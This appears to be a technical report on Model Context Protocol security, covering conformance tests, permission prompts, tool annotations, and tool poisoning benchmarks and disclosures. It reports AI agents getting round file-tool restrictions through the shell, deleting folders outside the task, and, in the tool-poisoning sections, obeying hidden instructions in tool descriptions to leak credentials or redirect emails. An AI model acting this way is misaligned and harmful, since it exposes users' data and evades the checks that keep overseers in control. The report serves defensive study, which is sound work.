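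| A server passes unsafe text to a database | Ordinary bug | The server's developer |

The database bug also breaks a mandatory rule, since servers MUST validate their inputs. A stricter specification would not have prevented it, because the developer needed to write the query safely, as in any other database program. Stricter rules could have prevented the missing logins, because developers can follow every current rule and still leave a dangerous server open. Padilla recommends that kits turn on OAuth by default for servers reached over HTTP, so that a developer would have to choose to remove it.

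### Tests before a proposal becomes final

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project now requires tests for many new rules. Its process rule SEP-2484 applies to proposals that change behavior another party can observe, such as the content of a message or an HTTP status code. Before such a proposal can become final, the project's conformance suite must include a test for it, and the proposal's sample implementation must pass. A separate file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, with either the check that covers it or the reason it isn't tested.

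Paul Carleton, a core maintainer who works at Anthropic, described the 2026-07-28 revision as the first to require these tests. Carleton (2026) also announced a hosted version that developers can use to test deployed clients and servers. In an earlier talk, *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Carleton said that the suite simulates attacks as well as ordinary exchanges.

The suite counts breaking a MUST as a failure and ignoring a SHOULD as only a warning, and a MAY needs no test. A test could therefore fail a client for sending a token to the wrong server, but could only warn about a kit that does not announce changed tools. The testing requirement is not retroactive, so older rules get tests only if somebody volunteers to write them.

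SEP-2484 requires no tests for rules about what a client displays or for advice on making software more secure, because another party cannot observe compliance. For example, a client must show which server a question comes from, but this rule needs no test. Developers could therefore use a development kit that passes every test to build a host that hides the server's name.

Test coverage of the new rules is uneven. The table in mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage* lists 17 checks for multi round-trip requests but none for SEP-2260, which stops servers from sending questions unconnected to a client's call. A server on the new revision has to put its questions in the reply to a call, and the suite tests that format, which makes the gap less serious. The tests also lagged behind the specification. According to the web framework Plain, the checks for 2026-07-28 were available only in alpha versions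 of the testing tool.

### Tiers and published results

*SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed ranking the official SDKs because developers had no standard way to find out which features each one supported. The Model Context Protocol project made the tests available in January 2026 and published the first tiers a month later. A Tier 1 SDK must pass every required test and a Tier 2 SDK must pass 80% of them, while Tier 3 has no minimum. Tests of experimental features and tests whose correctness is disputed do not count as required.

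The tiers broadly agree with the earlier clause counts. The table combines the tiers in Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* with the departures from the specification that Yang and colleagues reported.

| Kit | Current tier | Departures from 275 clauses | Of these, unconditional MUSTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | 80 | 18 |
| TypeScript | 1 | 82 | 20 |
| Python | 1 | 93 | 17 |
| C# | 1 | 98 | 22 |
| Rust | 1 | 116 | 26 |
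| Java | 2 | 106 | 24 |
| Ruby | 2 | 167 | 35 |
| Kotlin | 3 | 147 | 36 |
| Swift | 3 | 170 | 35 |
| PHP | 3 | 202 or 211 | 42 |

The PHP kit shows why a single score can mislead. According to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, an official audit in August 2026 found that the kit's server side passed all 67 tests, while its client side passed only 10 of 50. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned OAuth. The kit is a reasonable choice for a server, but not for a client that has to log in to remote servers.

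The perfect server score is also consistent with the earlier count of 200 or more departures from the specification, because the suite does not test all of it and the kit may have improved since that count.

Tiers also determine how quickly users get new protections. Maintainers must fix critical bugs, including serious security flaws, within seven days for Tier 1 kits and two weeks for Tier 2 kits. Tier 3 kits have no deadline. The Model Context Protocol project expected Tier 1 kits to support the July revision by its release, while Tier 2 kits have six months to add new features. A proposal can become final before any official kit supports it, according to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

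### Which features clients support

Sampling, roots and elicitation are optional, so a client can follow every mandatory rule without supporting any of them. In October 2026, *MCP Clients*, an unofficial guide on modelcontextprotocol.info, compared the documentation of five clients.

| Client | Tools | Roots | Sampling | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
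| Cursor | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| Visual Studio Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zed | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These are well-known coding products, and smaller clients seem to support less. In Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, all of the first 16 entries support tools, but only two support sampling, one supports elicitation and none supports roots. Some entries may be out of date, but server developers still cannot assume that a client can pass a confirmation question to the user.

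Support for the new revision is also hard to determine from documentation. Of the five clients in the table, only Claude Code has documentation that names the revision it supports. In August 2026, the gateway company Zuplo listed Claude Code among clients that still used the old handshake. By late October, Claude Code was trying the new revision first and falling back to the handshake if necessary, according to modelcontextprotocol.info, which connected it to a test server.

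In the same test, Claude Code declared support for roots and both modes of elicitation, but not sampling, which matches its documentation. Claude Code answers elicitation requests only in interactive terminal sessions, but it made this declaration during an automatic health check with no such session open. If it sends the same declaration during unattended work, a server could ask for confirmation when nobody is there to give it. The health check did not call any tools, so the test does not show what happens during a real task.

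## Permission prompts and tool annotations

The conformance tests cannot show whether a host asks its user for permission before running a tool. The host shows this permission prompt to the user, and MCP has no message for it. The server receives the same `tools/call` request whether the user read the arguments and agreed, a saved rule approved the call, or nobody looked at it.

### What MCP asks of the host

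The first revision of the Model Context Protocol already included the advice that a person SHOULD be able to deny any tool call. Under the current text, applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use and signal when it uses one. Clients SHOULD ask the user before sensitive operations and show the arguments before sending them to the server, so that the user can spot private data.

The specification does not define which operations are sensitive, what choices a prompt should offer or how long an approval lasts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) adds that MCP has no way to limit a user's consent to particular arguments or to withdraw it later. A host can therefore follow the advice whether it asks about every call or only once per tool. A stricter rule would be as hard to check for tool calls as for sampling, because the host itself would write any record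 of approval.

### A permission message between editor and agent

The Agent Client Protocol does define a message for requesting permission. It needs one because it splits the work that MCP gives to a single host. The agent runs the model and carries out the tool calls, but the editor controls the screen, so the agent has to ask the editor to show the user a permission prompt. The code editor Zed introduced the protocol in August 2025, with Google's Gemini CLI as the first agent, according to Zed's *Agent Client Protocol*.

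Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* describes the exchange in version 1:

1. The agent reports a tool call to the editor, with a title and a category such as read, edit or delete.
2. The agent sends `session/request_permission`, which names the call and lists the options.
3. The editor shows the options to the user, or answers according to the user's settings.
4. The editor returns the chosen option, or `cancelled` if the user has stopped the task.

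An option can be one of four kinds: allow once, allow always, reject once or reject always. With the two "always" kinds, the software remembers the choice for "this operation", but the protocol does not define how similar a later call must be to count as the same operation. An agent does not have to offer all four kinds. In *ACP*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complains that Cursor's agent leaves out "reject always", so people have to refuse the same unwanted tool repeatedly.

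A draft of version 2, which Agent Client Protocol (2026) published on 20 July, makes the question more precise. A request to run a command could look like this, in shortened form:

```json
{
  "method": "session/request_permission",
  "params": {
    "sessionId": "sess_42",
    "title": "Delete three old drafts?",
    "subject": {
      "type": "command",
      "command": "rm draft1.txt draft2.txt draft3.txt",
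      "cwd": "/home/user/projects/minutes"
    },
    "options": [
      { "optionId": "yes", "name": "Allow once", "kind": "allow_once" },
      { "optionId": "no", "name": "Reject", "kind": "reject_once" }
    ]
  }
}
```

Every prompt needs a title, and a request about a command must include the command and the full path of the folder where it will run. benbrandt, who proposed the change, explains that version 1 encouraged agents to put the wording of the prompt into the tool call's own title. In version 2, that could change how the call appears elsewhere in the editor. The draft of Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* also forbids agents from treating an answer they do not understand as approval.

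These rules standardize permission requests but don't require them. An agent MAY request permission, so one that deletes the drafts without asking breaks no rule. The editor MAY answer requests automatically. Version 2 also removes the methods that let an agent handle files and run commands through the editor, according to Agent Client Protocol. An editor that carries out an action itself can refuse it, but one that only displays the agent's permission requests can refuse only when the agent asks.

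### Hints about what a tool does

An MCP host has to decide which calls should trigger a permission prompt, and a tool's name may not give it enough information to decide. Since the March 2025 revision, servers have been able to attach tool annotations, which are their own hints about how a tool behaves. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains the four behavioural hints and how a client might use each one.

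| Hint | Question it answers | Value if the server omits it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the prompt if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
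| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people, sites or services? | Yes | Check its output for hostile text |

The defaults are worst-case values, so if the file server's developer adds no annotations, a host that follows the defaults treats even the tool for reading minutes as one that might destroy data. Many servers have no annotations, though, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

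Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server can label a tool that deletes data as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

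The compromise depends heavily on what "trusted" means, which the specification leaves to the client. According to the maintainers' post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Since the user has installed every server the host connects to, the rule excludes almost no servers in these clients. A company that runs its own servers can be more selective and let only those servers' read-only tools skip the prompt.

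An accurate hint can also make a tool seem safer than it is. A web search tool may be correctly labeled read-only, but the model can still put text from a private document into the search query. `openWorldHint` covers part of this risk by marking tools that reach outside parties, but it doesn't show whether a particular query contains anything private.

Hosts have made little use of annotations beyond deciding when to ask for approval. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest product in wide use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI to label trust and sensitivity. Such labels could help a host detect a dangerous combination of tools. For example, after a tool returns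 text from an untrusted source, the host could require approval for any call that might send data out. The maintainers advise against adding a hint that is useful only if it is true, because access control or a sandbox should provide that kind of guarantee.

### One call, five ways to decide

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old drafts from the `minutes` folder, and the model calls the file server's `delete_files` tool with three paths. The host could handle the call in one or more of these ways.

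| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | This call, as the prompt displays it | Effects that the prompt does not show |
| Always allow the tool | The tool's name | Different files in a later call |
| Rules over tools and arguments | The name and, for example, the paths | Another tool or command with the same effect |
| Sandbox | The files and network addresses a program tries to reach | Misuse of anything inside the permitted area |
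| Review by a model | The call and the context the host supplies | Wishes the user never stated |

Prompting the user each time works well here if the prompt lists the three files and the user knows which drafts matter. "Always allow" is convenient for the next batch of drafts, but it would let the model delete the final minutes without a prompt. A rule that permits deletion only in a `drafts` subfolder would prevent that, as long as the server deletes only the files named in the arguments.

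A sandbox would keep even a dishonest server out of other folders, but it can't protect the drafts, which the server must be able to delete. It also offers little protection against a remote server. If the minutes are in an online account, the server deletes them on its own machines with a valid token, and a sandbox on the user's computer can't stop it.

A reviewing model can compare the call with the user's request and detect that one of the three "old drafts" has yesterday's date. It might still treat the date as unimportant, and only the user may know that the file is the sole copy.

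### Prompts, filters and sandboxes in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues. Of the 290, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any damage. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label the full set and reviewed its work.

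The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything. In 31, a prompt appeared but showed the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. In one example, the user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex displayed a dense line of shell script for approval and offered to stop asking about that editing command altogether.

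Rules that restrict commands also failed often. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 cases to filters that inspected the text of a command instead of its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` does not block a line of Python that deletes the same file. In 77 cases, the agent could use the shell to get around restrictions on its file tools, such as by printing the contents of a file that those tools blocked it from reading. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule against the file server's `delete_files` tool therefore protects little if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

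Sandboxes restrict the effects of commands, but they contributed to 41 cases because they were poorly suited to the work. Some blocked tests and software builds that needed files outside the permitted area. When a command fails in the sandbox, several products offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and users who saw this offer repeatedly sometimes turned the sandbox off. Sandboxing reduces the number of prompts only if ordinary work succeeds inside the sandbox. Otherwise, users get prompts about leaving the sandbox instead of prompts about commands.

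Zhong and colleagues also compared the default settings of six coding products.

| Product | Changes to project files by built-in tools | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks first | Off until the user turns it on |
| Codex | Allows | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks first | Off until the user turns it on |
| Cursor | Allows | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
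| VS Code Copilot | Asks first | Off until the user turns it on |

Codex and Cursor let the agent edit the project freely but confine its shell commands, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot rely more on asking the user for permission. The table does not cover tools from MCP servers, which a product may treat differently.

The 290 reports cannot show which design is safer, because nobody knows how many sessions each product handled without trouble. People also rarely file a report about a prompt that prevented a mistake. The figures are most useful for showing how a safeguard failed once something had gone wrong.

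### "Always allow", with limits

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program between the host and its servers that lets users choose the scope of a lasting approval. For example, when an agent first searches for prices in `/project/sales/`, the user can allow searches of that folder from then on. If the agent later searches the user's home folder with the same tool, ConLeash prompts the user again. An ordinary "always allow" would let the second search run without a prompt.

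To compare two calls, ConLeash reduces each one to a boundary with four parts:

φ = ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, τ, *E*⟩

The parts of a boundary are where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the call has, such as reading or deleting. Each part is ordered from narrow to broad. A new call with boundary φ runs without a prompt if φ ⊑ φ′ for some boundary φ′ that the user has already approved, meaning that no part of φ is broader than the same part of φ′. An approval to read the sales folder covers reading one file in it but not deleting that file, because deleting is a broader effect. Users can also set rules that no later approval overrides, for example that files from outside the project must never go to outside recipients.

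A language model works out the four parts of each call, and fixed rules then make the decision. The paper's headline delay of 8.2 milliseconds covers only the rules. The model took 4.69 seconds per call, but the researchers expect that preparing and storing its answers in advance would remove most of the wait.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with the choices allow, deny and always allow, doing three tasks with each. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, and every lasting approval in ConLeash had a limit. Their earlier decisions let 41.9% of calls through without a new prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

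The trial was small, and it measured clicks and opinions rather than damage avoided. The participants may also have been more careful than they are at work. Thirteen of them had said beforehand that they use "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, yet they rarely chose it when the ordinary version offered it.

A second test used 50 recorded sessions of real work from six developers at two companies. The sessions contained 1,435 tool calls, and Li and colleagues judged that 291 of them went beyond what the user had approved. They replayed the sessions through ConLeash and through Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to check whether a call may go ahead.

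| Method | Crossings it caught, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| ConLeash | 278 (95.5%) |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 (2.1%) |
| Always allow the tool | 0 |

In one session, the agent working on project A deleted a folder in project B. Auto mode allowed this as an ordinary local file operation. ConLeash flagged it because the user's approval covered only project A.

The gap is weaker evidence about auto mode than it appears, because the comparison used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, while ConLeash looks for steps outside an earlier approval. Many of those steps may be harmless, such as opening a second project that the task needs. The share of crossings caught also does not measure how many needless prompts a user should expect.

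Li and colleagues assume that servers may be faulty but are not malicious. ConLeash bases its decisions on the arguments of a call, so it would not stop a server that accepts a request to read one file and then copies the whole folder.

### Rules that people write in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding what to allow before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study run in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

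One group approved or denied every action. A second group did so only when a model referred an action to them. The third group started by writing four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Review by a model | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
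| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules did not reliably save time either.

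Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private information. That rule would have blocked both unrequested actions in the category without interfering with the day's work, though participants could not have known this when they wrote it.

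In the automated review, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three that the tasks required. Every unrequested action that ran in that group therefore ran because a participant approved it. The experiment shows how people respond when a model refers every unrequested action, but not what happens when it misses a dangerous one.

Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the first round, so assignment was not fully random. The results were similar without them, but excluding them left only 16 rule-writers. The assistant was also imaginary, and people might answer differently if their own bank accounts were at stake.

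Even a "never" rule works only if software recognizes which tools the rule covers. Yan built a program that sits between host and server and uses a model to classify MCP tools from their names, descriptions and schemas. In a simulation, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan did not test it on deliberately misleading descriptions, which would probably make it miss more tools.

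### Does asking keep a person in charge?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that agents cannot be secure without people's decisions. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user would and would not accept, and a better model cannot recover information that the user never gave. Injected text that misleads the agent might also mislead a model reviewing the agent. A person who approves an action or names a permitted folder states an intention directly, so no model has to guess it.

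Wang and colleagues also cite industry practice. Of the 21 products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task, 16 let users set boundaries, and 14 let users write policies. These counts don't show whether the features protect anyone. They also say that no deployed product relies on a model alone to judge safety, which seems to conflict with Claude Code's auto mode. The ConLeash paper, which all three researchers also worked on, describes auto mode as replacing the user's judgement with a model's.

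The case against prompts is that people stop reading them. Wang and colleagues concede that users become "OK-button machines". For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with software practitioners and surveyed 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

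Still, 76.6% of respondents in the same survey said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These answers are self-reported and probably make the respondents seem more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues recruited many participants through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

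Data from Anthropic also support this. Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to a company figure that Salerno and colleagues cite. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were reasonable. To distinguish careless approval from careful approval, Anthropic would have to publish how often users approved something harmful.

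Yan's experiment comes closer to an answer because it fixed in advance which actions went too far. When people saw every action, they blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and approved the other 40%. Without prompts, all of the unrequested actions would have run. The study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up and is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the approvals. Some of the actions may have looked helpful. Thirty of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

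Fewer prompts would therefore solve only part of the problem. A prompt could also show how the action relates to the user's request, for example by stating that the task did not mention a phone call. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended. Their survey supports this approach, since 67.3% of respondents were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task.

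Isolation also changes how people answer permission prompts. In the survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, and three interviewees said they were less attentive there. This is reasonable if the sandbox covers everything the agent can use, but it is a mistake in a product such as Claude Code, whose built-in sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers.

For changes to local files, a host can instead ask for approval after the agent has made them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes back until the user has reviewed them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. YoloFS still asks before an agent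 reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo the reading of a password.

The same reasoning applies to much of what agents do through remote MCP servers. No file system on the user's computer can hold back an email, a payment or a deletion in somebody else's database. Hosts should save their prompts for these actions and show the recipient, the amount or the name of the record, so that the user can judge whether to approve them.

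## Tool poisoning: instructions hidden in tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, the model reads the instructions hidden in a tool's description before any permission prompt appears. It may carry them out with a different tool that the user trusts, without calling the poisoned one.

### How an unused tool does harm

Suppose a user connects a host to a mail server, a file server and a free currency converter whose developer is malicious.

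1. The client for the converter sends `tools/list`. The server returns one tool, whose description explains currency conversion and then adds a false rule about how to send emails.
2. The host puts this description into the model's context, next to the descriptions of the mail and file tools.
3. The user asks the model to email the meeting minutes to a colleague. The request has nothing to do with currencies.
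4. The model treats the false rule as part of how its tools work. It calls the mail tool with the attacker's address as the recipient.
5. The mail server checks the user's token, which is genuine, and sends the minutes.

The converter never receives a call. The host's log of tool calls shows only the mail tool, which the user trusts.

Every message in this exchange is valid. Model Context Protocol does require clients that use HTTP to drop a tool if its definition contains certain badly formed header settings, but this rule concerns format. A client could object to the converter's description only by judging that an instruction about email does not belong there, so the protocol layer cannot enforce honest descriptions.

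The host can intervene by checking the description before the model reads it, or by showing the user the recipient before the client sends the mail call. The host skips the second step if the user has chosen "always allow" for the mail tool.

### Changed descriptions and other servers' tools

A tool description may be hostile from the start, or the server may make it hostile after the user has approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. Comparing the new text with the approved text reveals a rug pull, but not a description that was already hostile when approved.

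In tool shadowing, a tool's description changes how the model uses another server's tool, as the converter's description does with the mail tool. A server can also combine the two methods by offering a harmless converter at first and adding the rule about email later.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so figures with the same label may measure different attacks. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of 25 attack types, uses "tool poisoning" for faked validation results and lists poisoned descriptions under other names. Some papers also use "tool shadowing" for a malicious tool that imitates a trusted one.

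Imitation is possible partly because tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. Under the specification, hosts SHOULD tell such tools apart, for example by adding a prefix, and SHOULD NOT rely on the name a server gives itself. A prefix helps the host send each call to the right server, but it does not stop the converter's description from influencing a call to the mail server.

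### The 2025 disclosure

The attack became widely known on 1 April 2025 through *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs. The company's Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor.

In the first experiment, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description led Cursor's agent to read files containing credentials and pass the contents to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its prompt showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view hid the stolen key. A prompt that displayed the full arguments would have given the user a chance to notice the key and refuse.

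The second experiment used shadowing. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted mail server and a malicious server, and the agent sent emails to the attacker even though the user had named a different recipient. The changed recipient was visible only in the arguments of the mail call.

These experiments show that the attack worked on one product, but not how often it worked. Invariant Labs called it a critical vulnerability in MCP and blamed the protocol for treating tool descriptions as trustworthy. The software developer Simon Willison, who discussed the disclosure that month, put more emphasis on the model's tendency to accept any text that sounds convincing. His explanation implies that changing the message format would not solve the problem, because any system that gives a model descriptions written by strangers has the same weakness.

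### MCPTox: 353 real tools, one poisoned description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of tool poisoning, using 353 tools from 45 real servers. In each test, they gave a model the descriptions of one server's tools plus a poisoned description, then made an ordinary request. They counted the attack as successful only if the model tried to carry out the hidden instruction with one of the real tools.

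The team tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-14b without reasoning (5.1%) and highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%). Attacks that altered an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded more often (46.7%) than those that made the model call an unrelated tool.

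The models seldom detected the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the hidden text, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself, which could also be dangerous.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but their results only partly support this. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. However, larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, and attacks succeeded about half as often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (34.3%) as against Microsoft's small Phi-4 (70.2%).

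Tests of other kinds of prompt injection cannot replace tests of tool poisoning. MCPTox took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox.

MCPTox measures the tool calls that models propose. Each test ends at the proposal, before a permission prompt or sandbox could stop the call, so the results don't measure the damage a user would suffer. The paper also gives a total of 1,348 cases, but the three types it lists add up to 1,497.

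### MCP-SafetyBench: longer tasks and more kinds of attack

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks also succeed during longer tasks. It ran 13 models on 245 tasks in areas such as financial analysis and web search, with real MCP servers and up to 20 steps per task. Each task contained one attack. Automatic checks recorded separately whether the model completed the task and whether the attack succeeded.

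Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These rates cover more than tool poisoning. About a quarter of the attacks came from the user's input or from tampering with the host, and attacks on the host succeeded 81.9% of the time.

The success of poisoned descriptions depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Descriptions meant to redirect a call to another tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other kinds averaged 19.1%. A model can therefore resist most poisoned descriptions and still be easy to steer towards the wrong tool.

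Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models (p = 0.78), which weakens the case that reasoning makes models more vulnerable in general. But MCPTox's comparison is cleaner because it switched reasoning on and off within the same model. The newest models in either benchmark date from mid-2025, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Seven clients compared

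In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues tested seven applications that people use, which neither benchmark did. For *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), they connected each application to a server with four poisoned tools designed to make it read private files, record the user's other tool calls, display a misleading link, and download and run a script.

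| Client | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

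Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, five were unsafe and seven were partial, meaning that the attack ran but with warnings or limits.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. They say every client except Gemini CLI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their own list shows that Cursor, Cline and Langflow differed too. Cursor's poor result could therefore be due to its models, its design or both. They also credit refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with stopping the file-reading attack in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. But Claude Code used the same model and was only partly protected against that attack, so the client probably made some difference.

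Some of the verdicts are also less clear than they look. The researchers count Gemini CLI and Claude Code as safe from the misleading link because both run in a terminal, where they found that such links could not be created. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script when "explicitly instructed", so the hidden text alone might not have made them run it. The researchers also rank Cline among the two most secure clients, although it ran the script and four other clients had no unsafe result.

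The more useful finding is that five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without examining them, and the other two had only partial checks. Most of these products relied mainly on the model to resist a poisoned description. All seven may have changed since the test.

### Tests of newer models

Poisoned descriptions still worked in 2026. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports tests of 18 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in 12 frameworks (libraries for building agents). The tests ran from 22 to 24 July 2026 and used the same system prompts and tool definitions for every model. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time in AG2, 16.6% in Pydantic AI and about 24% in both LlamaIndex and Google's ADK. Each figure is an average over strong and weak models, so it does not predict the rate for a leading model.

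The large difference between AG2 and LlamaIndex suggests that the software around the model can matter, but other research suggests its effect is smaller. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), which examines defences for a single agent, cites a cross-framework study that found significant differences between models but not between frameworks. It also cites a study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results.

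*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on WebMCP, a related system through which web pages offer tools to agents. The newer models resisted three of five description-based attacks better than the older models did, with no change on the other two. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted three of the five completely, but the other two attacks succeeded against it 38% and 50% of the time. Attacks on weaknesses in WebMCP itself almost always succeeded against both groups.

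Better models therefore seem to help, but unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since these tests, and the same rates may not apply to them.

### Showing users the full description

Defences against tool poisoning establish different things, and none of them proves that a tool is harmless.

| Defence | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the full description | The user had a chance to read it | Text that the user skims or misunderstands |
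| Asking again after a change | The user accepted the current text | A hostile instruction in the text the user accepted |
| Pinning a hash | The text is the same as when somebody approved it | Text that was already hostile; changes in the server's code |
| Signing | The holder of a particular key issued this text | A malicious or careless publisher |
| Scanning | The scanner found nothing suspicious | Hostile text that looks ordinary |
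| Separating servers' contexts | One server's description did not reach the model in another context | Hostile text within a context, or passed between contexts |

Invariant Labs recommends that hosts show tool descriptions to users and mark any text meant for the model. A user who read a currency converter's description carefully would probably question a rule about email. The specification only recommends making clear which tools the model can use, so a host can comply by listing just their names.

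In the seven-client comparison, Cline and Claude's command-line client displayed tool descriptions on their setup pages. These descriptions were harder to find once the tools were in use. Claude Desktop and Cline showed every argument in their permission prompts, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values.

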